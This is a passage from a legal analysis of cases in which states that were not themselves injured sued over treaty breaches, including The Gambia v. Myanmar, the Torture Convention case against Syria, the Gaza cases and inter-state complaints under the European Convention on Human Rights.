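Japan's failure to contest standing is weak authority, because a respondent that does not object concedes the point only for its own case. But an unharmed state did enforce a treaty about a shared natural resource, where no individual's rights were at stake. The whaling treaty also has no compromissory clause, so Australia could sue only because both countries had made optional clause declarations. That basis for jurisdiction proved less secure. In 2015 Japan amended its declaration to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea, and in 2019 it left the treaty.

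Canada and the Netherlands have used the Torture Convention much more directly. On 8 June 2023 they sued Syria over torture in its prisons and elsewhere since 2011, without claiming that Syria had harmed them. By their own count, they exchanged 66 diplomatic notes with Syria over three years, along with written statements of fact and law, and their delegations met Syria's twice before they requested arbitration. Syria did not attend the hearing, but argued in a letter that its duties under the Convention were owed individually and that the two countries had suffered no damage.

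In *Application of the Convention against Torture* (2023), an order of 16 November, the International Court of Justice answered by quoting its reasoning in Habré's case. It held that the two countries had standing *prima facie*, a preliminary finding that does not bind it later. Syria also raised an objection close to Xue's, that it had never accepted the Committee against Torture's power to hear complaints from other states. The Court replied that this appeared to have no bearing on its jurisdiction under Article 30.

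The Court then ordered provisional measures, which are binding interim orders. They required Syria to preserve evidence and take all measures within its power to prevent torture, according to JusticeInfo's *Top UN court orders Syria to stop torture programme*. This power matters to a claimant worried about future harm because the Court can act on a plausible claim and an urgent risk, years before it decides whether the respondent has broken the law.

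Canada and the Netherlands also ask for more than Belgium did. Besides an end to the violations, they want full reparation for individual victims, including compensation and rehabilitation. Article 48 supports such a request.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, before the two countries had filed their written case. They asked for more time to evaluate the emerging facts (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). Syria's representative told the International Court of Justice that he could not comment until he had consulted the new government. On 17 December, the Court extended the applicants' deadline to 3 June 2025 and Syria's to 5 October 2026 (*Application of the Convention against Torture*, 2024).

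The applicants met theirs. That same month, the transitional government welcomed their efforts and restated its commitment to ending torture, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Position Paper Issued by a Number of Syrian Civil Society Organizations*, which marked the case's third anniversary in June 2026. The organisations stress that the 2023 order binds the Syrian state whoever governs it, and they cite continuing reports of torture in government and non-government prisons. They also say the legal pressure pushed Assad's government to pass a law against torture in 2022, more than a year before the application, but that the law was not put into practice.

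## The Gambia v. Myanmar (2019 to 2026): an uninjured state wins a genocide case

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine, in western Myanmar. In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts there, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. At least 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, according to figures the Court later accepted.

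The Gambia sued Myanmar over these events on 11 November 2019. The Gambia is about 11,000 kilometres from Rakhine and did not claim that Myanmar had harmed any Gambians. Both countries were parties to the Genocide Convention, and Myanmar, unlike Rwanda, had joined without a reservation to Article IX. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, no uninjured state had brought a case under the Convention before.

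The Gambia sued with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of 57 states. The OIC had formed a committee of ministers, chaired by The Gambia, to seek accountability for the Rohingya, and in 2019 it asked the committee to take the matter to the Court. The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked for years at the UN tribunal for the Rwandan genocide.

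### An interim order in 73 days

The Gambia's application also asked for provisional measures, which the judges could rule on without yet deciding whether genocide had happened. Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, defended her country at The Hague in December 2019, describing an internal armed conflict that Rohingya attackers had set off.

On 23 January 2020 the judges, including the one Myanmar had appointed for the case, ruled unanimously for The Gambia. Myanmar had to take all measures within its power to prevent the killings and other acts listed in the Convention's definition of genocide, and to ensure that its army and any irregular units it directed or supported did not commit them. It also had to preserve evidence and report to the Court after four months, then every six months until the case ended. The judges refused The Gambia's request to order Myanmar to admit UN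 investigators. The Convention already required most of what they ordered, apart from the duties to preserve evidence and report.

### Who was really suing?

Myanmar raised four objections in January 2021. The army seized power less than two weeks later. Its representatives argued the objections in February 2022, although the rival government in exile wanted to drop them. The Court rejected all four on 22 July 2022.

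In one of its objections, Myanmar denied that any dispute existed when The Gambia filed its application. In another, it relied on its reservation to Article VIII, which allows parties to call on UN organs to act against genocide. The judges held that this article concerns the UN's political organs and does not govern access to the Court.

Myanmar also objected that The Gambia was a front for the OIC, the real applicant, which could not sue because it is not a state. The argument was not absurd, since the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), the UN body that collects evidence of crimes there, writes in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that The Gambia filed "on behalf of the 57 members" of the OIC.

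The judges unanimously rejected this objection because The Gambia had sued in its own name and relied on its own rights under the Convention. It remained the applicant even though an organisation had proposed the case and other governments had given it money and political support. Its motives had no bearing on jurisdiction. Myanmar also called the suit an abuse of process, but the Court dismisses a case on that ground only in exceptional circumstances, and it found none.

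This part of the ruling has received less attention than the part on standing, but it may matter as much to future claimants. A group of governments can share the cost of a case and choose as claimant the member with the clearest basis for jurisdiction and the least to lose by suing. The Gambia had little trade or diplomacy with Myanmar to put at risk.

### Bangladesh and the question of standing

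Myanmar's remaining objection was that The Gambia lacked standing. It conceded that an uninjured state might be able to invoke another state's responsibility, but said that this did not include a right to sue. Myanmar argued that any such right was secondary to that of the specially affected state, Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees. Bangladesh had joined the Convention with a reservation that required the consent of all parties to a dispute before it could go to the Court. In Myanmar's view, since Bangladesh had barred itself from suing without that consent, an uninjured state could not sue either.

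The ICJ held in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) that every party to the Convention holds the common interest in its own right. Any party can therefore invoke another's responsibility by starting proceedings, even without a special interest. Bangladesh had faced a large influx of refugees, but that did not reduce the rights of the other parties, so the judges saw no need to examine Bangladesh's reservation. It also did not matter that the victims were not Gambians, because a state that protects its own nationals abroad uses a different right, and the victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state.

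If Myanmar's argument had succeeded, probably no state could have brought the case under the Convention. Myanmar, the Rohingya's home state, was the respondent, and Bangladesh, which had sheltered them, could not have sued without Myanmar's consent. The judges had reasoned the same way in Belgium's case against Senegal.

Judge Xue Hanqin cast the only vote against The Gambia's standing, as she had opposed Belgium's ten years earlier. In her dissent she accepted that all parties have an interest in the prevention and punishment of genocide, but denied that this interest gives them a right to sue. She did not think the Convention's high purpose alone could establish such a right, and she gave more weight than her colleagues to the OIC's part in bringing the case.

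Her distinction between an interest and a right has force, since the Convention does not expressly allow an unaffected party to sue. But Article IX refers to disputes about "the responsibility of a State for genocide" and does not limit which parties may bring them. A more practical difficulty is that a judgment binds only the parties to the case. If The Gambia had prepared its case badly and lost, another party to the Convention could have made the same accusation, and Myanmar would have had to answer it again.

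States with similar concerns can take part without bringing their own suits, because Article 63 of the Court's Statute lets parties to a treaty intervene to give their views on its interpretation. Eleven states intervened in this case. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did so jointly, and the Maldives, Slovenia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Belgium and Ireland did so separately. The joint group urged the Court not to make genocidal intent so hard to infer that findings of genocide would become almost impossible.

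### Proving intent from eleven thousand kilometres away

A state with no connection to a place usually has no evidence from it, so The Gambia relied heavily on a UN fact-finding mission and on the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which supplied nine analytical reports and forty witness statements. When the Court heard the merits from 12 to 29 January 2026, three witnesses and an expert testified for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar.

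The Gambia had to prove both the acts and an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely announce such an intent. The Court can infer it from a pattern of conduct, but only when no other inference is reasonable. In 2007 it applied this test to Bosnia's claim against Serbia and found genocide only at Srebrenica. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent that massacre and to punish its perpetrators. In 2015 it found no genocide in Croatia's case against Serbia.

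On 19 November 2026 the Court held for the first time that a state had itself committed genocide. The judges considered the long record of discrimination and hate speech against the Rohingya, the targeting of their villages, the sexual violence, the attacks on children and the scale of the operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they accepted that the armed group's attacks had happened but found many features of the army's response inconsistent with fighting insurgents. They concluded that Myanmar had intended to destroy the Rohingya of northern Rakhine, a substantial part of the group.

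The Gambia did not prove that Myanmar had imposed conditions of life calculated to destroy the Rohingya physically, which the Convention also lists as an act of genocide. Khaled Elmahmoud's *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the conditions had not been shown to be capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group. Driving a population out is not in itself genocide, but the judges held that the suffering it causes can amount to serious mental harm, which is another of the listed acts.

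The fifteen judges voted separately on each point of the operative clause, the binding part of the judgment:

| Finding or order | Votes |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | 9–6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by people acting alongside its forces | 9–6 |
| It did not breach the Convention through direct and public incitement of private persons | 14–1 |
| It failed to punish genocide and related acts | 11–4 |
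| It failed to pass the laws the Convention requires | 14–1 |
| It broke the 2020 order to preserve evidence | 11–4 |
| It must pass those laws | 14–1 |
| It must investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute and punish them | 13–2 |
| It must give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | 9–6 |
| It must let the displaced return, restore their property and take other steps of restitution | 10–5 |
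| It must compensate for what restitution cannot repair | 10–5 |
| It must report within two years | 10–5 |

### Why six judges disagreed

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress, the judge appointed by Myanmar, wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought an intent to expel the Rohingya or to punish them collectively could reasonably explain the army's conduct, so an intent to destroy them was not the only reasonable explanation.

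Five of these six had voted in 2022 to let The Gambia sue, so the narrow majority is weak evidence of how firmly the Court accepts suits by uninjured states. It does show that having standing doesn't make a claim easier to prove.

Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), attributes the split mainly to how the judges handled evidence. Both sides said they were applying the test from the Serbian cases, but in those cases the Court could rely on judgments of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. For Rakhine it had mainly reports by UN investigators, and the dissenters thought these did not establish genocidal intent even if everything in them was true. Milanovic thinks the majority kept within a reasonable reading of the definition of genocide but was more flexible about facts than the Court used to be.

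The dissenters also doubted that the evidence of mental harm was strong enough. Elmahmoud reports that they warned against confusing the suffering that any expulsion causes with the acts that make up genocide. This criticism is serious because the Court has long distinguished genocide from ethnic cleansing, and a looser standard would blur that distinction in later cases. But if the Court insisted on findings from a criminal trial, a government could protect itself by keeping investigators out and suspects at home. The judges divided almost evenly on this question, and the Court's membership may have changed by the next case.

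Some of the dissenters supported other parts of the judgment. Nolte and Kress agreed that Myanmar had failed in its duty to punish, and Tomka and Xue voted for the order to investigate. Tomka also voted for restitution and compensation, although he had voted against the finding of genocide.

### Reparation for people who are not the claimant's own

Belgium had asked only that Senegal end its breach, whereas The Gambia also sought reparation for the Rohingya. Article 48(2)(b) of the International Law Commission's text supports such a claim, but the Commission acknowledged in its 2001 commentary that the rule involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it went somewhat beyond what states had done until then.

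In EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig call state practice "scarce to non-existent", a point Myanmar also made in its written defence. Their one arguable exception is the Netherlands' argument in an arbitration with Russia over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship.

Article 48(3) of the Commission's text also holds uninjured states to the conditions that injured states must meet, including the rule on the nationality of claims. Read strictly, this rule would prevent an uninjured state from claiming for foreigners, the only people for whom it would normally claim. In its 2022 judgment, the Court had treated nationality as irrelevant to the right to sue, but had left open whether The Gambia could obtain reparation.

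In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ considered The Gambia's standing to request remedies as a separate question (paras. 581–590), then granted much of what it had requested. According to Hofbauer and Janig, the Court had never before ordered restitution, or compensation where restitution is impossible, at the request of an uninjured state. The judgment gives Article 48(2)(b) the judicial support it had lacked since 2001, and it should help Canada and the Netherlands, which are seeking the same remedies for torture victims in Syria.

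The order requires Myanmar to allow and facilitate the safe, voluntary and dignified return of displaced Rohingya and to give back or replace their property. Myanmar must also help find the disappeared, reunite families and provide rehabilitation for the injured. By contrast, after its Srebrenica finding in 2007, the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation and treated its declaration that Serbia had broken the law as sufficient. Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026), written while the judges were deliberating, had warned against repeating that approach.

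The Court refused The Gambia's most far-reaching request, that Myanmar give citizenship to all Rohingya, most of whom have none under the country's 1982 citizenship law. It considered this "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate. Judge Leonardo Brant and Navi Pillay, the judge appointed by The Gambia, criticised the refusal in a joint declaration. Their objection is understandable, because the Court found in the same judgment that the Rohingya faced continuing and structural exclusion, and treated this as a reason to demand guarantees of non-repetition. Returning refugees would be entitled to protection from persecution and discrimination but could still lack citizenship.

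The Court was unusually strict about non-repetition. It normally presumes that a state will not repeat conduct it has declared unlawful, but Hofbauer and Janig note that this presumption is missing here. The Court weighed the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and Myanmar's persistent denial that it had done any harm counted against it.

Myanmar may not carry out the order. The day after the judgment, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called it unfair, according to Agence France-Presse's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). Judgments are binding and final, but according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the Court cannot enforce them, and non-compliance is a matter for the UN Security Council. China, which has a veto there, has voiced concern about the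 Court exceeding its powers. The government also does not control all the land to which refugees would return. In December 2024 the Arakan Army, a rebel force, completed its capture of Maungdaw, the township many of them had fled.

### Who speaks for the Rohingya?

The judges left the amount and form of compensation to a later phase. Myanmar must first report what restitution it has made and what compensation it proposes. The Gambia will be entitled to respond, but the Rohingya will not, because they are not a state.

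In the compensation phase, a state can be entitled to claim on behalf of victims without any mandate from them, an issue that *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai, 2026) raises. Article 48 requires the claim to be in the victims' interest, but neither it nor the Court's Statute sets out a procedure for finding out what they want. Some refugees may put return first, while others may refuse to go back without citizenship. Families who lost relatives may want individual payments, while community organisations may prefer schools and clinics. The Gambia would have to choose between these demands or combine them, and no refugee could appeal against its choice. The Court's rules also allow the parties to settle a case without consulting anyone else.

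The Gambia has so far consulted Rohingya voluntarily. Its delegation at the 2026 hearings included members of the Free Rohingya Coalition, the Rohingya Justice Initiative and the Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK. They presumably had some influence, but they needed an invitation from The Gambia to take part. At the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, victims can take part through their own lawyers.

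Victims can lose control of their claims when a state sues for them, as happened in India after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. India passed a law that gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government demanded more than $3 billion and in 1989 settled for $470 million, without giving the victims a hearing. The Gambia's government isn't accountable to the Rohingya even through elections, as India's was to the Bhopal victims.

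Compensation for mass atrocities is hard to calculate even when the claimant is the victims' own state. In 2022 the Court, after appointing experts, awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in lump sums against Uganda for damage in the war of 1998 to 2003. Congo could distribute the money through its own institutions. For the Rohingya, somebody would have to create a fund, decide who qualifies and reach claimants spread across camps in Bangladesh, Rakhine and other countries. Moffett (2026) observes in *Repairing a Genocide* that no earlier reparation scheme had explicitly made a state's commission of genocide the basis for eligibility, so there is no model to copy.

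### Two cases about Gaza

South Africa filed the next major case of this kind on 29 December 2023. It alleges that Israel is committing genocide against Palestinians in Gaza, which Israel denies. Like The Gambia, South Africa relies on Article IX and claims no injury of its own. Israel did not contest South Africa's standing at the first hearings, and the Court provisionally found that South Africa had standing.

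The court ordered provisional measures on 26 January 2024, four weeks after South Africa's application. Israel had to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, punish incitement and enable humanitarian aid. In March the court ordered it to ensure the unhindered provision of aid, in full cooperation with the UN. On 24 May, by thirteen votes to two, the court ordered it to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The same sentence of the order went on to mention conditions of life that could destroy the Palestinian group. Israel read it as forbidding only operations that would create such conditions, and continued the offensive.

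In South Africa v. Israel, the Court has not yet ruled on whether genocide has taken place. By 2026 twenty other states had filed declarations of intervention, and observers do not expect a judgment before 2029. Milanovic thinks the judges' disagreement over Myanmar is clearly relevant to this case. South Africa will probably cite the majority's use of UN reports, and Israel will probably cite the joint dissent.

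Nicaragua went further on 1 March 2024 by suing Germany, accusing it of facilitating genocide in Gaza, or at least of failing to do everything possible to prevent it. Nicaragua relied on the Genocide Convention among other sources of law, and asked the Court to order Germany to suspend military aid to Israel and resume funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

On 30 April 2024 the Court declined, by fifteen votes to one, to order provisional measures. Germany had explained that it examined each arms export for the risk of grave crimes, and that the value of its export licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Its contributions to UNRWA were voluntary. But the Court also refused Germany's request to strike out the case, because it found no manifest lack of jurisdiction. It later gave Nicaragua until July 2025 and Germany until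 July 2026 to file their main written arguments. The Court has not yet ruled on its jurisdiction or the merits.

The duty to prevent genocide makes such a suit conceivable. In Bosnia's case the Court held that the duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use the means reasonably available to it, even if these might not have been enough. The duty requires due diligence about a future harm, which is unusual in a treaty about a crime. But the Court added that a state breaches the duty only if genocide follows.

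Nicaragua's case against Germany also faces the rule that defeated Portugal's case over East Timor. The Court may have to find that Israel has committed genocide before it can find that Germany failed to prevent it, and Israel is not a party to the case. A judgment against Israel in South Africa's suit might remove this obstacle, though not for some years.

### What the interim orders prevented

The judgment came seven years and eight days after The Gambia filed its application, and more than nine years after the killings began. The preliminary objections took about eighteen months. Written pleadings on the merits, with extensions for Myanmar, then ran until December 2024, and the hearings began thirteen months later. If Myanmar takes the full two years allowed for its report, the Rohingya will not see its compensation proposal until November 2028.

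For most of that time, the order of January 2020 was the only protection the Court provided. About 600,000 Rohingya had remained in Myanmar, and the army did not carry out another expulsion on the scale of 2017. It is impossible to say how much the order contributed, because by then the army had already emptied much of northern Rakhine and faced far more scrutiny.

The order did not stop Myanmar from destroying evidence. The Court found that in May 2020, about four months after the order, Myanmar burned and destroyed what was left of at least five Rohingya villages, and that in 2021 it built at least one government base on the site of another village. It found no other breach of the order. Outsiders can check compliance with the duty to preserve evidence more easily than compliance with a duty to prevent genocide, because they can compare a site before and after.

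The order also did not stop more Rohingya from fleeing Rakhine. Around 150,000 more reached Bangladesh between early 2024 and mid-2025, many of them to escape the war between Myanmar's army and the Arakan Army. The order required Myanmar to take all measures within its power to protect the Rohingya, but that power was shrinking, and the order did not bind the Arakan Army.

In Gaza, the Court issued its orders within weeks, and Israel was much better able to carry them out. But Israel blocked all aid for about eleven weeks from March 2025. That August, the UN-backed body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, a finding Israel rejected. The Court has not yet decided whether Israel complied with its orders. In Myanmar's case, it ruled on compliance only in the final judgment, more than six years after the villages burned.

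## Ireland v. United Kingdom and other state complaints under human rights treaties

The Gambia had to persuade the International Court of Justice that an unharmed state could sue under a treaty that did not expressly say so. The European Convention on Human Rights has expressly allowed such suits since it entered into force in 1953. Under what is now Article 33, any party may refer to the Strasbourg Court "any alleged breach" of the Convention by another party. Unlike an individual applicant, the state does not have to be a victim of the breach. The respondent does not have to consent separately, because every state accepts this procedure when it joins the Convention.

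Governments have rarely used the inter-state procedure. *Inter-State Applications Against the United Kingdom* counts 47 applications in 38 cases by December 2024, while individuals file tens of thousands of applications with the Strasbourg court each year. In some respects, though, the inter-state cases go further than anything else the Court has decided.

### A murder trial and the public order of Europe

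In August 1956 an Italian customs officer died after a quarrel with young men in Fundres (Pfunders in German), a village in Italy's largely German-speaking far north. An appeal court convicted six of them of murder. They were Italian citizens, but Austria complained to the European Commission of Human Rights that their trial had been unfair. According to the Commission's *Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility of Application No. 788/60* (1961), Austria alleged that the courts had refused to hear two witnesses, that they had treated the accused as political murderers before convicting them, and that four of the six members of each jury were ethnic Italians.

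Italy objected that it had owed Austria nothing at the time of the trial and the first appeal, because Austria joined the Convention only afterwards, in September 1958. The Commission disagreed. In its view, the parties had set up a common legal order to protect individuals, which they guaranteed collectively, rather than exchanged rights to serve their national interests. A government that complained was therefore raising a matter that affected the "public order of Europe", not enforcing a right of its own. Any other party could have complained about the trial, so Austria could too once it had joined.

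The Commission saw Austria as something like a public prosecutor, who can act on offences committed before their appointment. The Court did not go that far in Habré's case, where it held that Belgium could not complain about anything Senegal had done before Belgium was bound by the Torture Convention.

Austria still lost because the Commission found no violation. The governments of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, accepted that finding in the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution (63) DH 3* (1963).

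### Four governments against the Greek colonels

Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about Greece in September 1967, five months after army officers seized power in Athens. Austria had an obvious interest in the German speakers of northern Italy, but these four states had no such connection with Greece, and none claimed that the regime had harmed its nationals. Greeks could not complain themselves, because individual petitions were then optional and Greece had not accepted them.

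The four governments first challenged the decrees that had suspended constitutional rights, and in 1968 they added allegations of torture. Members of the Commission heard witnesses in Strasbourg and Athens. In November 1969 the Commission reported that no public emergency had justified the suspension of rights and that the Athens security police practised torture. The following month Greece renounced the Convention and left the Council of Europe to avoid being suspended. It rejoined the Council after the regime fell in 1974.

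The complaint did not directly free anybody, but in little over two years it produced an authoritative finding of torture against a government that individuals could not bring before the Commission. The same four states and France complained about Turkey's military government in 1982 and settled in 1985, after Turkey indicated that it expected to lift martial law within eighteen months. These two cases are the Convention's clearest examples of governments acting for people with whom they had no special tie.

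### Ireland v. United Kingdom

In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began detaining suspected members of the Irish Republican Army without trial. Police subjected fourteen detainees to what became known as the five techniques: hooding, continuous loud noise, hours of standing against a wall, deprivation of sleep, and deprivation of food and drink. In December 1971 Ireland complained about these interrogations, other ill-treatment and the detention laws themselves.

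By the time the case reached the Strasbourg Court, the United Kingdom no longer contested the Commission's finding that the techniques had breached the Convention. It had abandoned them in 1972, and in February 1977 its Attorney General gave an unqualified undertaking never to reintroduce them. The British government argued that a ruling would now serve no purpose. It cited the 1974 judgments in which the International Court of Justice declined to decide New Zealand's and Australia's claims over French nuclear tests because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. The European Court of Human Rights (1978) ruled anyway, holding that its judgments serve "to elucidate, safeguard and develop" the Convention's rules as well as to settle cases. This is a considerable advantage for a claimant acting in the general interest, because a respondent before the International Court of Justice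 may be able to end a case with a promise, leaving the claimant without a statement of the law.

The judges said that, besides mutual promises between governments, the Convention creates "objective obligations" that benefit from collective enforcement. A party may demand compliance with those obligations without showing, for example, that the measure it challenges has harmed one of its nationals.

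In Ireland v. United Kingdom, the Strasbourg Court also considered whether a state could challenge a law before anyone had applied it. Individuals generally cannot, although the Court makes exceptions for people whom a law puts directly at risk, such as possible targets of secret surveillance. A state can, because it may complain of any "breach", and a breach can result "from the mere existence of a law" that introduces, directs or authorises measures incompatible with the Convention.

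The judges limited this right in two ways. The text of the law must be clear enough to make the breach immediately apparent; otherwise, the court will look at how the authorities interpret and apply it. And a state does not breach the Convention merely by lacking a law that forbids a particular violation, since it may protect people in other ways.

Ireland gained little from the principle it had established. The detention rules let the authorities hold some suspects indefinitely, with almost no access to a judge. The Strasbourg Court had doubts about both points but accepted the rules as emergency legislation, partly because the ordinary courts had made up for some of the defects. It also rejected the claim that Britain had discriminated by using detention mainly against republicans.

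The European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that the five interrogation techniques were inhuman and degrading treatment. It also held, by thirteen votes to four, that they were not torture, although the Commission had found that they were. In 2018 it refused to revise that ruling in light of documents from the British archives. Ireland had not asked for compensation but wanted Britain to prosecute those responsible. The European Court held that it had no power to order prosecutions. The International Court of Justice later claimed that power in the cases against Senegal and Myanmar.

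### What a government still has to show

An individual must normally use the remedies available in national courts before going to Strasbourg. Austria argued that this rule could not apply to a state acting in the general interest, but the Commission disagreed. It then rejected Austria's complaint about the juries because the accused could have asked for a trial elsewhere and had not.

The exception covers legislation and what the Strasbourg Court calls a practice, meaning similar breaches that are numerous and connected enough to form "a pattern or system". A state that complains of a practice in order to stop it or prevent it from recurring need not wait for the victims to go to court. But it must not ask for a ruling on each victim's case, so Ireland presented individual detainees only as illustrations.

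An applicant also has to act within four months (six until 2022) of the final national decision or, if there is no remedy to use, of the act itself. For a continuing practice, the period begins only when the practice ends. Ireland came close to the limit in its most recent case, applying to Strasbourg on 17 January 2024 over the United Kingdom's Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act, which had become law on 18 September 2023. The Act offered conditional immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the conflict, so Ireland was using the right it had won in 1978 to challenge legislation.

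The hardest condition to meet comes from Article 1, under which a state owes the Convention rights only to people "within [its] jurisdiction". The phrase means, roughly, people on the state's territory or under its control abroad, and does not refer to a court's jurisdiction. In 2021 the Strasbourg Court held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that Russia did not have jurisdiction over people caught in the five days of active fighting in August 2008, because neither side controlled the area in the chaos.

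The judges took a broader view of jurisdiction in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. They held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in eastern Ukraine from 2014, for attacks across the country after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. They reasoned that Russia's planned and sustained attacks had given it enough authority over the people affected to bring them within its jurisdiction. Russia left the Council of Europe in March 2022 and took no part in the later proceedings, but it remained answerable for its conduct until 16 September 2022, when it ceased to be a party to the Convention.

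The Strasbourg Court still applies its older, narrower approach to jurisdiction when a danger crosses borders without soldiers. In April 2024, on the same day as the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, it rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. It held that the other states' emissions did not bring people in Portugal within those states' jurisdiction.

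### Compensation for people, paid to governments

Turkey invaded northern Cyprus in 1974 and has occupied it since. Cyprus filed a complaint in 1994, and the European Court of Human Rights found numerous violations in 2001. In May 2014 it ordered Turkey to pay €90 million. According to the Court's *Q & A on Inter-State Cases* (2025), €30 million was for the relatives of 1,456 missing people, about €20,600 per missing person, and €60 million was for Greek Cypriots living in an enclave on the Karpas peninsula.

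Turkey argued that the Convention did not provide for compensation in cases between states. The judges held that it did, but only for the benefit of individual victims, because human rights violations injure individuals, not governments. Cyprus therefore had to distribute the money to the victims under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, but Turkey had still not paid a decade after the judgment. The Strasbourg Court followed the same approach in 2019, when it awarded €10 million for at least 1,500 Georgians whom Russia had expelled.

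The principle also prevents governments from using Article 33 to collect debts owed to them. In 2020 the Strasbourg Court refused to hear Slovenia's complaint that Croatian courts had stopped a Slovenian bank from recovering loans. Slovenia owned and controlled the bank, so it would have ended up with any compensation.

### Why so few complaints, and why they take so long

| Case | Complaint | Finding on the merits |
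|---|---|---|
| Greek case | September 1967 | November 1969 |
| Ireland v. United Kingdom | December 1971 | January 1978 |
| Cyprus v. Turkey | November 1994 | May 2001 (compensation 2014) |
| Georgia v. Russia (II) | August 2008 | January 2021 (compensation 2023) |
| Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia | March 2014 | July 2025 |

In an ordinary Strasbourg case, national courts have already established most of the facts. When a state complains of a practice, the international judges often have to establish the facts themselves, sometimes without the respondent's help. The Commission heard a hundred witnesses on just sixteen illustrative cases from Northern Ireland, and the Strasbourg Court criticised Britain for not always cooperating. The Court required proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it was willing to draw strong inferences from the evidence and consider how each government had behaved.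 The Council of Europe has since asked a group of experts to propose better ways of handling state complaints, including how to establish the facts.

Wars also produce more individual complaints than any court can deal with quickly. In July 2025, about 9,500 individual applications related to the conflict between Russia and Ukraine were pending before the European Court of Human Rights.

Governments rarely complain on behalf of strangers, and the slowness of the process does not explain why. The Strasbourg Court had sixteen inter-state cases pending in July 2025, thirteen of them from the conflicts between Russia and its neighbours or between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In nearly all sixteen, the applicant had its own people or territory at stake. The closest to an exception is Ukraine's complaint that Russia assassinates its opponents at home and abroad, but Ukraine has its own interest in bringing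 it.

A government that complains about a friendly state damages the relationship and may attract a complaint in return, for the benefit of people who do not vote for it. Since 1998 victims have also been able to apply on their own, which gives governments an excuse not to act. Ireland and the United Kingdom are close partners, and Ireland brought its 2024 case only after years of objecting to the British plans. By October 2026 the British government was working on legislation to replace the 2023 Act, according to The Irish Times' *British attorney general to approve future prosecutions of former UK soldiers* (2026). Britain had changed its government in the meantime, so the lawsuit was only part of the reason.

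### The UN committees

Some UN human rights treaties, like the Torture Convention, let one party complain about another to an expert committee. Article 41 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows such complaints only if both states have accepted the procedure in advance. That procedure took effect in 1979, and no government is known to have used it.

The Convention on Racial Discrimination makes the procedure automatic for all its parties, yet no state used it for almost half a century either. In March 2018 Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut ties with it and expelled its citizens. Palestine complained about Israel the next month. The committee agreed to hear Qatar's complaints, but Qatar dropped them after making peace with both governments in 2021. The Court, however, dismissed Qatar's parallel lawsuit against the Emirates,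 ruling that the Convention does not cover discrimination based on current nationality.

Israel objected that it had no treaty relations with Palestine, which it does not recognise as a state. The committee proceeded anyway, partly because it considered that human rights treaties are not bargains between governments, much as the European Commission had reasoned in 1961. It then appointed a conciliation commission, which reported in 2024, but the two states did not settle. The procedure at least produces independent findings for an applicant that cannot bring a respondent before any court.

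### Complaints about harm that has not happened yet

No inter-state complaint under these treaties appears to have rested only on a future danger. Challenges to legislation come closest, since a state can bring one before the authorities have used the law against anyone. The Strasbourg Court can also order interim measures where there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. It did so in December 2018, when Russia had already captured three Ukrainian naval vessels and was holding their crews.

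Article 33 requires a present breach, not past harm. *KlimaSeniorinnen* shows what such a breach might look like. The Strasbourg Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules, although much of the harm still lay ahead. A government would not have to pass the victim-status test that the individual women failed, so it could in principle bring a similar complaint about a neighbour's lax supervision of chemical plants, laboratories or AI systems.

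The 1978 judgment would make the complaint harder, because the applicant would have to show not only that a law was missing but also that the respondent's other safeguards were inadequate. It would also have to prove the danger. On climate change, the judges could rely on a broad scientific consensus, but the Tahitian residents had no such consensus to support them when they warned of an accident at the French test site.

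Even with that evidence, the government could probably complain only about danger to people within the respondent's jurisdiction. For example, Austria could argue that Italy was failing to protect Italians living near a dangerous plant. But if the plant's fumes might drift into Austria, the climate ruling of April 2024 suggests that Austria could not rely on the Convention to protect Austrians, the people it would be most likely to act for.

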